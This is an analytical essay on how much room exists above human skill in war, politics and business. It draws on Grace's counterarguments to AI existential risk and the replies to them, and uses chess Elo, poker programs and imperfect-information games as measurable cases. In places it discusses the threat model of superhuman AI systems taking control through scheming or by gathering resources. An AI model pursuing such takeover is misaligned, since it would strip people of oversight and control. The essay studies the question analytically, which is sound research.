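# How much room there is above human skill in war, politics, business and science

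## The doubt about room above human level, and how that room is measured

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Arithmetic has a lot of headroom, since a pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, while tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful child can play it perfectly. Headroom matters in debates about artificial intelligence because one argument for catastrophic risk assumes that AI systems much smarter than people could overpower humanity. To do so, they would have to beat people in strategic domains, which are areas such as war, politics and business where results depend on what other agents do. They would also need a decisive edge there, meaning an advantage large enough to settle who holds power, not just to win somewhat more often.

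Some safety researchers doubt that anyone could have such an edge. Skilled people may already be close to the best possible play in these contests. Or better play may be possible, but noise (everything affecting an outcome that no player could foresee or control) may cancel most of its benefit. These two doubts are easy to confuse, but testing them requires different evidence.

Katja Grace named the headroom doubt and stated it briefly in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Grace breaks the usual argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems will tend to pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. They might take control quickly, through new technology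 or scheming, or slowly, by gathering more money and influence than people do. By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Headroom is one of several gaps she finds in the third claim.

### Where Grace sees room

In some tasks, people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. Besides tic-tac-toe, Grace lists solving a Rubik's cube reliably and extracting energy from fuel. In other tasks, such as designing forks, people already get most of the possible value. A machine might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers do, but it could not make one twice as good, because she reckons forks are already 95% as good as they can be. In a third group, improvement soon becomes intractable. Complexity theory sets limits on how efficiently any method can solve certain problems, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small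 measurement errors grow until the forecast is worthless. She thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. The concern for war and politics is that they belong to this third group, where tasks lack headroom because they are too complicated, rather than too simple like tic-tac-toe.

She names four kinds of task where a lot of room seems likely:

- Competitive tasks, where the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's. Extra skill keeps paying for as long as the opponent keeps competing.
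- Tasks where doing the same thing twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking time is what limits the speed.
- Tasks where theory suggests that the best performance is radically better than anything yet seen. She wonders whether chess is one, and says she doesn't know.
- Tasks where people use very inefficient methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so one could have predicted that machines would outdo them at arithmetic. Grace suspects that she thinks about macroeconomics with intuitions meant for water.

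She guesses that the domains that would decide a struggle for control have "a lot" of headroom, "but it isn't obvious".

The classification does not settle hard cases such as war, which is competitive, like the tasks with room above human level, but also chaotic, like the tasks without it. Even competitive tasks have room only while players can still improve and the improvement affects the result. In tic-tac-toe, extra skill is worthless once both players have stopped making mistakes.

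Grace also points out that in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the prize is fixed. An AI system may beat every human and still gain no more than the human winners did. If every firm buys better advertising software and customers grow harder to persuade, nobody ends up ahead. She imagines brilliant virtual prosecutors facing brilliant virtual defence lawyers, with verdicts much as before. Such a contest therefore has plenty of room for better players to displace worse ones, but no room to increase the total.

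The fixed total matters for how much AI will enrich the world, but who ends up in charge depends on how the prize is divided, so a fixed total is no reason for reassurance on that question. The courtroom example is reassuring because both sides have the software. Grace also notes elsewhere in the post that "control" is vague and not strictly zero-sum, so a two-player game is only a loose model of a contest for control.

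### Does cognitive ability decide who holds power?

Grace thinks clever people plainly do not run everything, though one might expect them to if intelligence won strategic contests. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world. Many people who become famous through their intelligence are performers, such as writers and comedians, who display it to impress people. Engineers and scientists, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related point about chief executives.

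This evidence is weaker than it looks. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything. The earnings figure is an average for an ability that is not rare. About one person in 44 scores 130 or more on the usual scale, and an employer who wants that much intelligence can hire it. A commenter on Grace's post objected that most of the very highest earners probably score above 130, where studies seldom measure. Averages are also a poor guide to the extremes, so the slight shift among politicians could hide a large difference there. For illustration, if two groups follow the same bell curve but one is shifted up by half a standard deviation, the higher group has nearly five times the share of people more than three standard deviations above the lower group's average.

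Grace anticipates a different objection, that people are so alike in ability that comparing them shows nothing. She answers that the human range in chess is wide. The best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while guesses at the distance from amateur play down to random moves run from 400 to 2,800 points. That seems right, but it has an implication she does not discuss. A 2,000-point gap in chess decides the result almost every time. If the same spread of ability exists in politics but does not decide results there, something must explain the difference. Results may be noisy, IQ tests may measure the relevant skill badly, or money, allies, legal rights and a trustworthy reputation may matter more than skill. Her evidence does not show which explanation is right, and only noise would still protect people against an AI system that was good at the relevant skill and had acquired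 those resources.

Grace argues more convincingly that most human power comes from knowledge and organisation that a whole society has built up. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, and the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. So we should not expect a single system slightly smarter than a person to match what a society can do. One of her notes gives an exception. Suppose several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten. Then humanity as a whole cannot solve a ten either, and the first machine that can has passed both the best individual and all of society at once. How much one superhuman system could do in a strategic domain depends heavily on whether the domain works like the weapons project or like the mathematics problem. Grace also accepts that quantity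 matters, and that AI systems as capable together as a million human civilisations could probably take over the present one.

### The replies, and a stronger version of the doubt

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied that October in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They defend a different version of the argument, in which people keep building more capable systems until one can overpower humanity, rather than asking whether a somewhat superhuman system could. Much of Grace's list then becomes a question of when this will happen. On headroom, they point out that the risk argument requires room only in taking power and in some economically valuable tasks, so that companies have a reason to build powerful systems. It therefore doesn't matter whether there is room in tasks involving forks or Rubik's cubes.

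The logic is correct, but the dispute is about whether there is room above human skill in taking power, and Jenner and Treutlein offer no argument that there is. They say only that it seems very clear to them and guess that most of their readers will agree. They also take the claim to mean that AI will be better at taking over the world than people are at defending against it. That could be true with very little room above human skill, if the defence were bad. Their change of framing doesn't fill this gap in the argument either. More capable systems will eventually overcome an obstacle that only requires more capability, but if strategic contests have a ceiling just above human level, building more capable systems won't get past it.

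They do give a reason to expect pressure towards that ceiling. If one party gets an AI system that places election advertisements extremely well, the other party will find it harder to win and will want a stronger system. This explains why people would keep paying for strategic skill, but not how many votes that skill would move.

Sceptics have since grown bolder. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will "blow past" human performance in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think many other tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error that comes from randomness in the task itself, and that people are already close to that limit. Their examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They treat chess as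 an exception because it rewards fast sequential calculation and most of life does not. They also insist that AI be compared with trained people, preferably in teams, who have simple automated tools. Grace had made a similar remark about art, where a machine of late 2022 would far outpace an artist of 2015 but might hardly outpace a 2022 artist who had the same software. The measured gap can therefore shrink or widen depending on who the machine is compared with, even if the machine stays the same.

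The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the same year, accepts that some error is irreducible but questions why the limit should be the best human performance. Skill has a long tail, so the best performer in a city of a million beats the best in a village of a hundred, and better tools beat both. Evolution on the savannah did not particularly favor the most accurate possible forecasting. The group compares treating the current champion as the limit to timing the fastest sprinter at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. They concede that forecasting was a well-chosen example and may have little room left for improvement.

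This answers the bare assertion that people are near the limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is. The history of broken records is compatible with a limit slightly above the best human or one enormously above. Barak and Edelman argue that the world is too unpredictable for better long-range planning to give an advantage. That is also a claim about where the limit lies, and it too needs measurements.

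### Three things that "room" can mean

The cleanest available measurement is distance from a known optimum. In tic-tac-toe, one can list every position and count how often a human player's move throws away a win or a draw. The same is possible in chess near the end of the game, when few pieces remain and computers have worked out the result of every position. Nobody knows the optimum for most games or for any real-world strategic domain. Poker researchers use a partial substitute called exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it.

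Measuring the win rate against the best humans requires no knowledge of perfect play, only an opponent and enough games. The win rate captures what matters in a struggle, which is who wins, and it already includes the effects of luck. But it gives only a lower bound on the room above human level, because even if one program beats the champion nine times in ten, a later one may win more often. A low win rate is ambiguous, because the champion may play almost perfectly or luck may decide most games.

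Real-world gain is the change in something people care about outside the contest, such as money, votes, territory or lives saved. It can be small when the other two measures are high, or large when they are low. A chess program can win every game and produce no real-world gain. A trading firm that predicts prices correctly 51% of the time has a low win rate but may still grow rich if it can trade often and cheaply enough.

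Much of the disagreement about headroom comes from confusing one of these measures with another. Grace's fork is about distance to an optimum, her earnings figures are about real-world gain, and Jenner and Treutlein's interpretation is about win rate.

### The Elo scale

Games researchers usually report win rates as Elo differences, after the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The system starts from the effective win rate, the share of games won with each draw counted as half a win. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected effective win rate E is

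E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The players share the points in the ratio 10^(D/400), so each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio by ten. Solving for D gives the rating difference implied by the results: D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)).

| Rating advantage | Effective win rate | Points scored for each point conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 51.7% | 1.07 |
| 35 | 55% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
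| 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 |

An Elo difference is based on results, so it reflects luck as well as skill. If a coin toss decides half the games between two players, the better player can expect to win at most 75% of them, even by winning every game that skill decides. That win rate corresponds to a difference of about 190 points, however large the gap in skill. Elo also gives each player a single number, which works badly in games where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

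### Chess, where nothing is hidden

Chess is the natural place to begin measuring, because its results closely reflect the quality of the players' moves. Both players see the whole board, so there is no hidden information (facts that only one side knows), and there are no dice.

Magnus Carlsen had the highest human chess rating, 2804, at the start of December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), a report on the international chess federation's monthly figures. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were each 12 points behind, which makes Carlsen a 51.7% favourite against either. He had just lost almost 20 points during part of one event in Budapest.

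Chess programs are rated on separate lists. In May 2026 CCRL (2026), a volunteer project that plays programs against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. That is 988 points above Carlsen's rating, which the formula converts to an effective win rate of 99.7% for Stockfish. Carlsen could expect about one draw in every 150 games and no wins.

That subtraction is not quite valid, because a rating has meaning only relative to the other players in the same pool, and the programs on this list play each other, never people. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, though both lists cover variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. The 264-point difference does not mean that the program itself became stronger.

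A rougher comparison, based on thinking time, avoids the problem. When the Stockfish developers released version 11 in 2020, they estimated that on an ordinary four-core processor it could play evenly against the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had 90 minutes, the program would have about five and a half seconds. The estimate did not come from a match, but it implies a gap of roughly the same size as the ratings do, and the program has improved a good deal since.

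The best programs have not reached the limit either. According to the Stockfish team's release notes, version 18, released in January 2026, is up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and version 19, released that September, adds up to 44 more. If programs can still improve that much within a year, 988 points is more likely to understate the room above Carlsen than to overstate it.

Near the top, though, the rating scale begins to compress. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other programs. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. It won more than six games for every loss, but because 62% of the games were draws, its score was only 64% (counting a draw as half a win), which is a lead of about 100 rating points. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts suspect, even a perfect player could do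 no better than draw with an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. Elo differences between very strong players would then shrink towards zero even though their moves still differed in quality.

The three best players in the world are within 12 points of one another, yet computers have shown that there is something like a thousand points of room above them. Someone who had never seen a computer play might reasonably conclude from the small gap between the players that they had reached the limit of the game. So when the leading generals, investors or campaign managers are about equally good, this is very weak evidence that they are close to the best possible.

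But chess is also about as favourable to skill as a contest can be. The rules never change, and a program can easily play millions of practice games against itself. Chess proves that a large gap can exist without the best humans noticing it, but it doesn't establish whether strategic domains contain such a gap, or whether the gap would be visible in results that also depend on luck.

### Repeated contests and long plans

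Even where luck keeps a side's edge small in any single contest, repetition can enlarge it. Suppose one side wins each contest with probability 55%, an advantage of 35 Elo points. Moving first gives roughly the same advantage in games between chess programs, where White scores 54.6% across the nearly two million games in the CCRL fast-game archive. The stronger side wins the majority of 11 contests about 63% of the time, and the majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time. In 101 contests it needs 51 wins and averages 55.6, with a typical variation (standard deviation) of five.

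This holds only if the contests are independent. If one common cause, such as a recession or a change in the weather, decides most of them, 101 contests amount to little more than one, and the figure falls back towards 55%. The calculation also assumes that the opponent does not learn from defeat and that the stronger side survives its losses. An investor making thousands of small trades comes fairly close to these conditions, unlike a country fighting a war for its existence.

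Repetition also bears on Grace's complaint that nobody has shown why intelligence should win out over a head start in money or allies. Suppose two sides share 20 units of a resource and stake one unit on each contest until one side has them all. If they start with ten units each, a side that wins 55% of contests ends up with everything about 88% of the time. If that side starts with one unit against 19, it does so about 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a side with no edge. With a 200-point advantage, which means winning 76% of contests, a side that starts with one unit ends up with everything about 68% of the time. So a large edge often overcomes a large head start, but a small edge does not do so reliably. This calculation leaves out compounding, in which gains from one contest improve the odds in the next. Compounding would make things harder for a poor challenger at the beginning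 and easier once it had pulled ahead.

Each necessary step added to a plan, by contrast, lowers its chance of success. If a plan has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds 0.9^10 of the time, or about 35%. With 20 steps, the figure is 12%. This arithmetic underlies Grace's picture of a world with little headroom, where plans can become only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty overwhelms them.

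The same multiplication magnifies differences in skill. A planner who succeeds at 80% of steps completes the ten-step plan 11% of the time, less than a third as often as one who succeeds at 90%. How much a better planner can improve on 90% depends on why steps fail. If all the failures are mistakes, a better planner can remove them and approach certainty. If half of the 10% failure rate is noise, no planner can exceed 95% per step, or about 60% for the whole plan.

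Plans in real life also allow second attempts. If each failed step can be retried once, with the same 90% chance of success, the ten-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time. A plan to seize power may allow fewer second attempts than most plans, because a failed step can alert the people it was aimed at.

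## Poker: how far luck dilutes skill

Unlike chess, poker involves hidden information and chance. In Texas hold'em, the form that researchers have studied most, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with everyone else. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. A player can win with bad cards by betting until the others fold, or play perfectly and still lose to an unlucky last card. Before each hand, two players must put in small fixed bets. The larger is the big blind, and players measure their results in big blinds won per 100 hands.

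### What an unbeatable strategy can win

Every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves has an equilibrium strategy, a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. This holds for poker as long as the players take turns in each seat, since one seat may have an advantage (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019).

In poker, an equilibrium strategy has to include random choices. Suppose the pot holds $100, all the cards are out, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another $100. If one in three of these bets is a bluff, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, because a call wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 otherwise. An alert opponent will stop calling a player who bluffs less often, so that player's good hands earn less, and will call more often against one who bluffs more. An equilibrium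 strategy sets all such frequencies across the whole game so that even an opponent who knew them all could not profit.

Poker has a ceiling because two perfect players break even. An equilibrium strategy wins from a human only through the human's own errors, so if the best humans made very few, no machine playing this way could beat them by much.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a machine might depart from the equilibrium strategy. That strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, and on average it breaks even against any opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy still breaks even, but always choosing paper would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. If the opponent noticed, they could switch to scissors and win every round.

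Exploitability measures this risk as a strategy's average loss to the opponent best suited to beat it. It is 0.25 per round for the player who favours rock, 1 for the player who always chooses paper, and zero for the equilibrium player.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is a move that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is a reasonable move made too often or too rarely. Equilibrium play profits only from expected-value mistakes, which players can make often in poker but never in rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium strategy's win rate against a human is therefore a lower bound on what an ideal opponent could win. The upper bound is the human's exploitability.

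Most poker programs have been designed to achieve only the lower figure. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of game-playing programs, notes that they do not exploit weak opponents as a human would. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm gave two reasons for this. A program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent usually becomes exploitable itself, and the methods known then needed too many hands to learn an opponent's habits.

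### Learning from regret

The programs find their strategies with a method called counterfactual regret minimization. A program plays against itself, at first choosing actions at random. After each hand, it calculates what every other available action would have earned at each of one side's decisions, which it can do because it has both sides' strategies. For each action, it subtracts what the current strategy earned on average from what that action would have earned, and adds the result to a running total called the action's regret. In the next hand, it chooses actions with higher regret more often. Then the two sides swap roles, and the process repeats many millions of times.

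Two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, show how this works. The program begins by choosing each option a third of the time, and its opponent plays paper. Rock would have scored −1, paper 0 and scissors 1. These scores average 0, so the regrets are the same numbers. Only scissors has a positive regret, so the program plays it next and loses to rock. Rock would have done one point better and paper two points better, which brings the total regrets to 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors. In the standard version of the method, the program now plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third.

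The current strategy keeps changing sharply, but in a two-player zero-sum game its average over all the rounds converges to an equilibrium. The method needs no examples of human play, so human habits don't limit what it can find.

### Four programs

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. Cepheus used a faster variant of regret minimization. Limit hold'em has about 10^13 decision points, few enough for a computer to work through the whole game and calculate how much the best possible opponent could win against a strategy on average, so the claim did not depend on a match against people.

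No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, and the two-player version has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to go through. Programs therefore group similar hands and similar bet sizes, solve the resulting smaller game, and work out finer details during play.

*DeepStack* (2017), by Matej Moravčík and colleagues, describes a poker program that looks a limited distance ahead at each decision. It uses neural networks to estimate what the resulting positions are worth, given the cards each player might hold. Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against it. After an adjustment for luck, the program won 48.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider five a sizable margin, and someone who folded every hand would lose at most about 75. Careless play by the professionals probably accounts for some of this wide margin. Only 11 of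 them finished the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for, and those 11 lost at a lower rate, 39.4.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) describes Libratus, a program that played four leading specialists in the two-player game in January 2017. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days for a share of $200,000, and Libratus won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. It used a precomputed strategy for the early betting rounds and calculated a more detailed one whenever a hand went further. During the match it also identified which of its opponents' bet sizes its strategy handled poorly and calculated better responses to them, but it did not try to exploit weaknesses in the opponents' play.

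Pluribus played the usual six-player game in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything, because each player may compute a different equilibrium and the combination may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm gave up the guarantee and tested whether the same methods could still beat good players. In the main experiment, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million, played 10,000 hands against one copy of the program. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies.

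| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33, one at a time | 44,852 | 48.6 | 2.0 |
| Libratus | 4, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 | about 4 |
| Pluribus | 5 at the table | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Pluribus, five copies | 1 at the table | 10,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The standard error is the typical error that luck leaves in an average. For DeepStack and Libratus, it follows from the published confidence interval and significance level. The win rates cannot be used to rank the programs, because the opponents and the games differed. The main Pluribus result is imprecise, since the true edge could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly ten.

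The amount of computation needed for superhuman poker also fell very quickly. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus required more than 15 million processor-core hours. Pluribus computed its basic strategy in 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent, and played on two ordinary server processors.

### How many hands an edge takes to show

Over 100 hands, luck moves a player's result by far more than 4.8 big blinds. The published errors imply a standard deviation of about 75 big blinds per 100 hands for the main Pluribus experiment, 140 for Libratus and nearly 240 for DeepStack. A round figure of 100 is reasonable for calculations.

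If d is the edge and s the standard deviation, both per 100 hands, then after n blocks of 100 hands the standard error is s/√n. For the edge to stand two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck, n has to be

n = (2s/d)² = (200/4.8)² ≈ 1,736

That is about 174,000 hands, and half of all matches that long would still fall short of the threshold through bad luck. To clear it about five times in six, the expected margin would have to be three standard errors, which takes roughly 391,000 hands.

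Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report that the professionals played about 180 hands an hour across four tables, typically for four hours a day. At that pace, 174,000 hands would take about 240 days.

| Hands | Average winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
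| 720 (one evening) | 35 | 268 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 480 | 1,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 4,800 | 3,162 | 94% |
| 174,000 | 8,350 | 4,170 | 98% |

One evening's result is very weak evidence of who plays better. A player with Pluribus's edge finishes an evening ahead 55% of the time, about the advantage White has in games between chess programs. Libratus had three times that edge, but it was playing a more volatile game, and by the same arithmetic each specialist could expect to finish ahead of it on nearly four evenings in ten.

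The number of trials needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to edge, so an edge half as large takes four times as many trials to detect. The same formula applies to contests that end in a win or a loss, where the standard deviation of one result is about 0.5. It takes about 100 contests to detect a 60% win rate, 400 to detect 55%, and 10,000 to detect 51%. No pair of countries has fought 400 wars, so we could not tell from the historical record whether one side's generals were good enough to win 55% of the time.

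Bad luck can also bankrupt the better player before the edge shows in the results. For someone who plays indefinitely at the same stakes, the chance of eventually losing everything is about e^(−2dB/s²), where B is the starting sum. With an edge of 4.8, that chance is 38% for a player who starts with 1,000 big blinds and under 1% for one who starts with 5,000. A skilled player can therefore rely on a small edge only with enough money to survive losing runs, and without staking too much on any one hand.

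### Taking luck out of the score

The researchers managed with 10,000 hands because they adjusted the winnings with AIVAT, a method that estimates how lucky each event was and subtracts that luck.

Suppose that before the last card, the program's position is worth ten big blinds on average over all the cards that could come. The card that comes makes the position worth −20, which is 30 big blinds of bad luck. If the program goes on to lose 25, the 30 is added back and the AIVAT result is a gain of five. AIVAT also corrects for the program's random choices between actions, because the researchers know the probabilities the program used. It also estimates how the program would have done with the other hands it might have held at that point. It cannot correct for the humans' choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

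The correction for each random event averages zero over its possible outcomes, so bad estimates of what each position is worth remove less of the noise but do not favour either side. In the Pluribus experiments, AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of about nine, which reduces the standard deviation from 75 to 25. The number of hands needed for an edge of 4.8 to reach two standard errors then falls to about 10,900, close to the number played in the experiments.

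The gain in precision was larger for DeepStack. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives its raw win rate as 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 22, and its adjusted win rate as 48.6, with a margin of four. The researchers would have needed about 1.4 million hands to get that precision from the raw scores.

AIVAT works because a program can report the probability of every action it might have taken, and because the rules fix the odds of every card. A general or a chief executive can't report those probabilities, and nobody knows the odds of chance events in wars or markets. Skill in those domains may be just as real as in poker but much harder to measure.

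### Room that professionals had not noticed

Strong professionals win around five big blinds per 100 hands, according to Provost and colleagues, presumably much of it from weaker players. The poker program Pluribus won about as much from elite players, which is a large edge by professional standards. Another program, Libratus, had an edge about three times as large.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, quotes an interview in which Brown recalls how professionals reacted to Libratus. A computer had lost to top players in 2015, and many people concluded that programs were far from being a threat. After Libratus won, players told the researchers that they had not believed anyone could beat top humans by such a margin. Libratus won even though the researchers gave the professionals a record at the end of each day of every hand it had held, including those it would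 normally have kept secret. Brown concluded that poker has a much higher skill ceiling than people had thought.

Top players might still have fallen short of the best possible play after years of competing for large sums, because they could only compare themselves with one another, as the leading chess players once did. In poker, luck also makes those comparisons less reliable. A professional who found a way to win an extra two big blinds per 100 hands would need about a million hands to confirm the improvement from results.

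One thing they had missed was the overbet, a bet much larger than the pot. Players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus would sometimes bet thousands of dollars into a pot of one or two hundred. Experts associated such bets with bad players and had mostly ignored them. Overbets can work because they let a player bluff more often. When a player bets $100 into a $100 pot, a third of those bets can be bluffs before calling becomes profitable. If the bet is $10,000, almost half can be. An opponent with the second-best possible hand then faces close to a coin toss for an enormous sum, and Brown remembers the professionals agonising for minutes over these decisions.

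Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Professionals also thought it was a mistake to open a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, but Pluribus did this far more often than they did. Its play supported their view that most players should not enter a pot by just calling the big blind. Human theory was therefore partly right, but its errors were large enough for a program to win steadily.

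Professionals now train with solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium play for a given situation. *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026), a product report for PokerNews, describes a commercial solver that can analyse the first betting round of a nine-player tournament hand in seconds, even from a phone. The same analysis used to take around 30 minutes. A companion piece, *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026), describes a feature that lets users enter an opponent's typical mistakes and compute how to exploit them. Players have therefore learned some of what the machines found. How much of the gap they have closed is unclear, because the matches against Libratus and Pluribus took place before most of this training, and players can't consult a solver at the table or memorise 10^161 decision points.

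### Language models at the table

General-purpose language models play much worse than solvers but are improving fast. In March 2026 Provost and colleagues reported results from 5,000 hands per model against GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium program. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as a player who always folded. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16. It still misread its own cards about 2% of the time, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched. It was also predictable, because after an opponent's opening raise it raised again only with its very best hands.

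That spring Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 against the same program. The model lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands playing unaided, surprisingly close to the 14.7 that the human specialists lost to Libratus. The opponents were different, so we can't tell from these results whether the model or the specialists played better. When Li and colleagues gave the model a library of expert advice and limited it to sensible actions, its loss fell to 5.7. A simple program that followed the same advice without a language model lost 13.2, so both the model and the advice contributed to the improvement.

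These scores probably overstate the models' skill, because a near-equilibrium opponent does not exploit mistakes in how often they choose each action. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) finds that models can discuss poker fluently without mixing their actions in the right proportions. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three small open models on five simple games with hidden information, including two miniature versions of poker. The equilibrium strategy varied its action with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, but in 10 of these the model always chose the same action. An opponent who set out to exploit such habits could win much more than the solver did.

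Weak opponents can also make a model look strong. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played 900,000 hands against one another, with each set of cards dealt twice and the seats swapped to reduce luck. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly ten times Pluribus's rate against professionals. Its successor's losses to GTO Wizard AI suggest that it was far below the ceiling. Despite its average edge, GPT-5.2 won only 57% to 76% of its matches, depending on the opponent. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third in total winnings because it won so much from the weakest. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the ten at chess, lost money at poker.

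A model's unaided score matters less if the model can use other software. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that consult a solver during play. A model that can do this reliably needs little poker skill of its own and gains the solver's advantage over human players.

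## Stratego and Fog of War chess

Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, so a program can consider every hand an opponent might hold. A general or chief executive faces far more unknowns. The board games Stratego and Fog of War chess also hide much more than poker does, and programs have recently beaten the best human players at both by wide margins.

### What the players cannot see

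Stratego is a two-player war game on a ten-by-ten board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest to them. Most are soldiers of various ranks, and the rest are bombs and a flag, which cannot move. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually captures the lower. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, count more than 10^33 ways to arrange the pieces.

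Fog of War chess has nearly the same rules as ordinary chess, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. The first player to capture the enemy king wins. Nobody has to announce a check, so a player can lose the king to a piece they never saw.

Less is hidden in Fog of War chess than in Stratego, but the amount changes quickly. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, found that at a typical point in a game, about 17,000 positions were consistent with what a player had seen. That number can jump from hundreds to millions and fall back within a few moves.

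Each player also has to consider what the other knows. In two-player hold'em, both players know that the true deal is one of about 1.6 million combinations, which a computer can hold in memory. In Fog of War chess, the equivalent set can exceed 10^18 positions. It includes every position that can be reached through a chain of doubts, where White cannot rule out a second position, in which Black could not rule out a third, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which nine such steps connect two positions that look unrelated, although each player has made only two moves. The best poker methods rely on working through the whole set, which is impossible in Fog of War chess.

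### Why a perfect player sometimes loses

If a player's moves in Fog of War chess were predictable, the opponent could in effect see the whole board, as in ordinary chess. Strong players therefore have to choose some moves at random.

For example, in one common opening, White advances a pawn and Black replies with a pawn move that opens a diagonal to the black king. White can bring the queen out to attack the king along that diagonal, or bring out a knight to threaten the pawn. Black has no move that deals with both threats. If White always moved the queen, Black would always protect the king, and if White never did, Black could safely protect the pawn. White does best by usually moving the knight and occasionally the queen, which gains almost a pawn on average.

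Black's best play also sometimes leaves the king exposed, and Black loses it if White happens to attack. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a result only on average, so even a beginner who makes the right two moves will sometimes beat a perfect player.

A program that plays this way also takes gambles that a strong player would normally avoid against a weaker opponent. In one endgame, Zhang and Sandholm's program was slightly behind and gave up a rook for an even chance of winning at once. That is probably right against a perfect opponent, but against a poor one it would be wiser to play on and wait for mistakes. Results against weak players can therefore understate how much better such a program is.

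### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego program called Ataraxos, which learned without studying human games. One network arranges the pieces, and another chooses moves and estimates who is winning. Both start with no knowledge of good play and learn by playing against themselves, becoming more likely to make the choices that led to wins.

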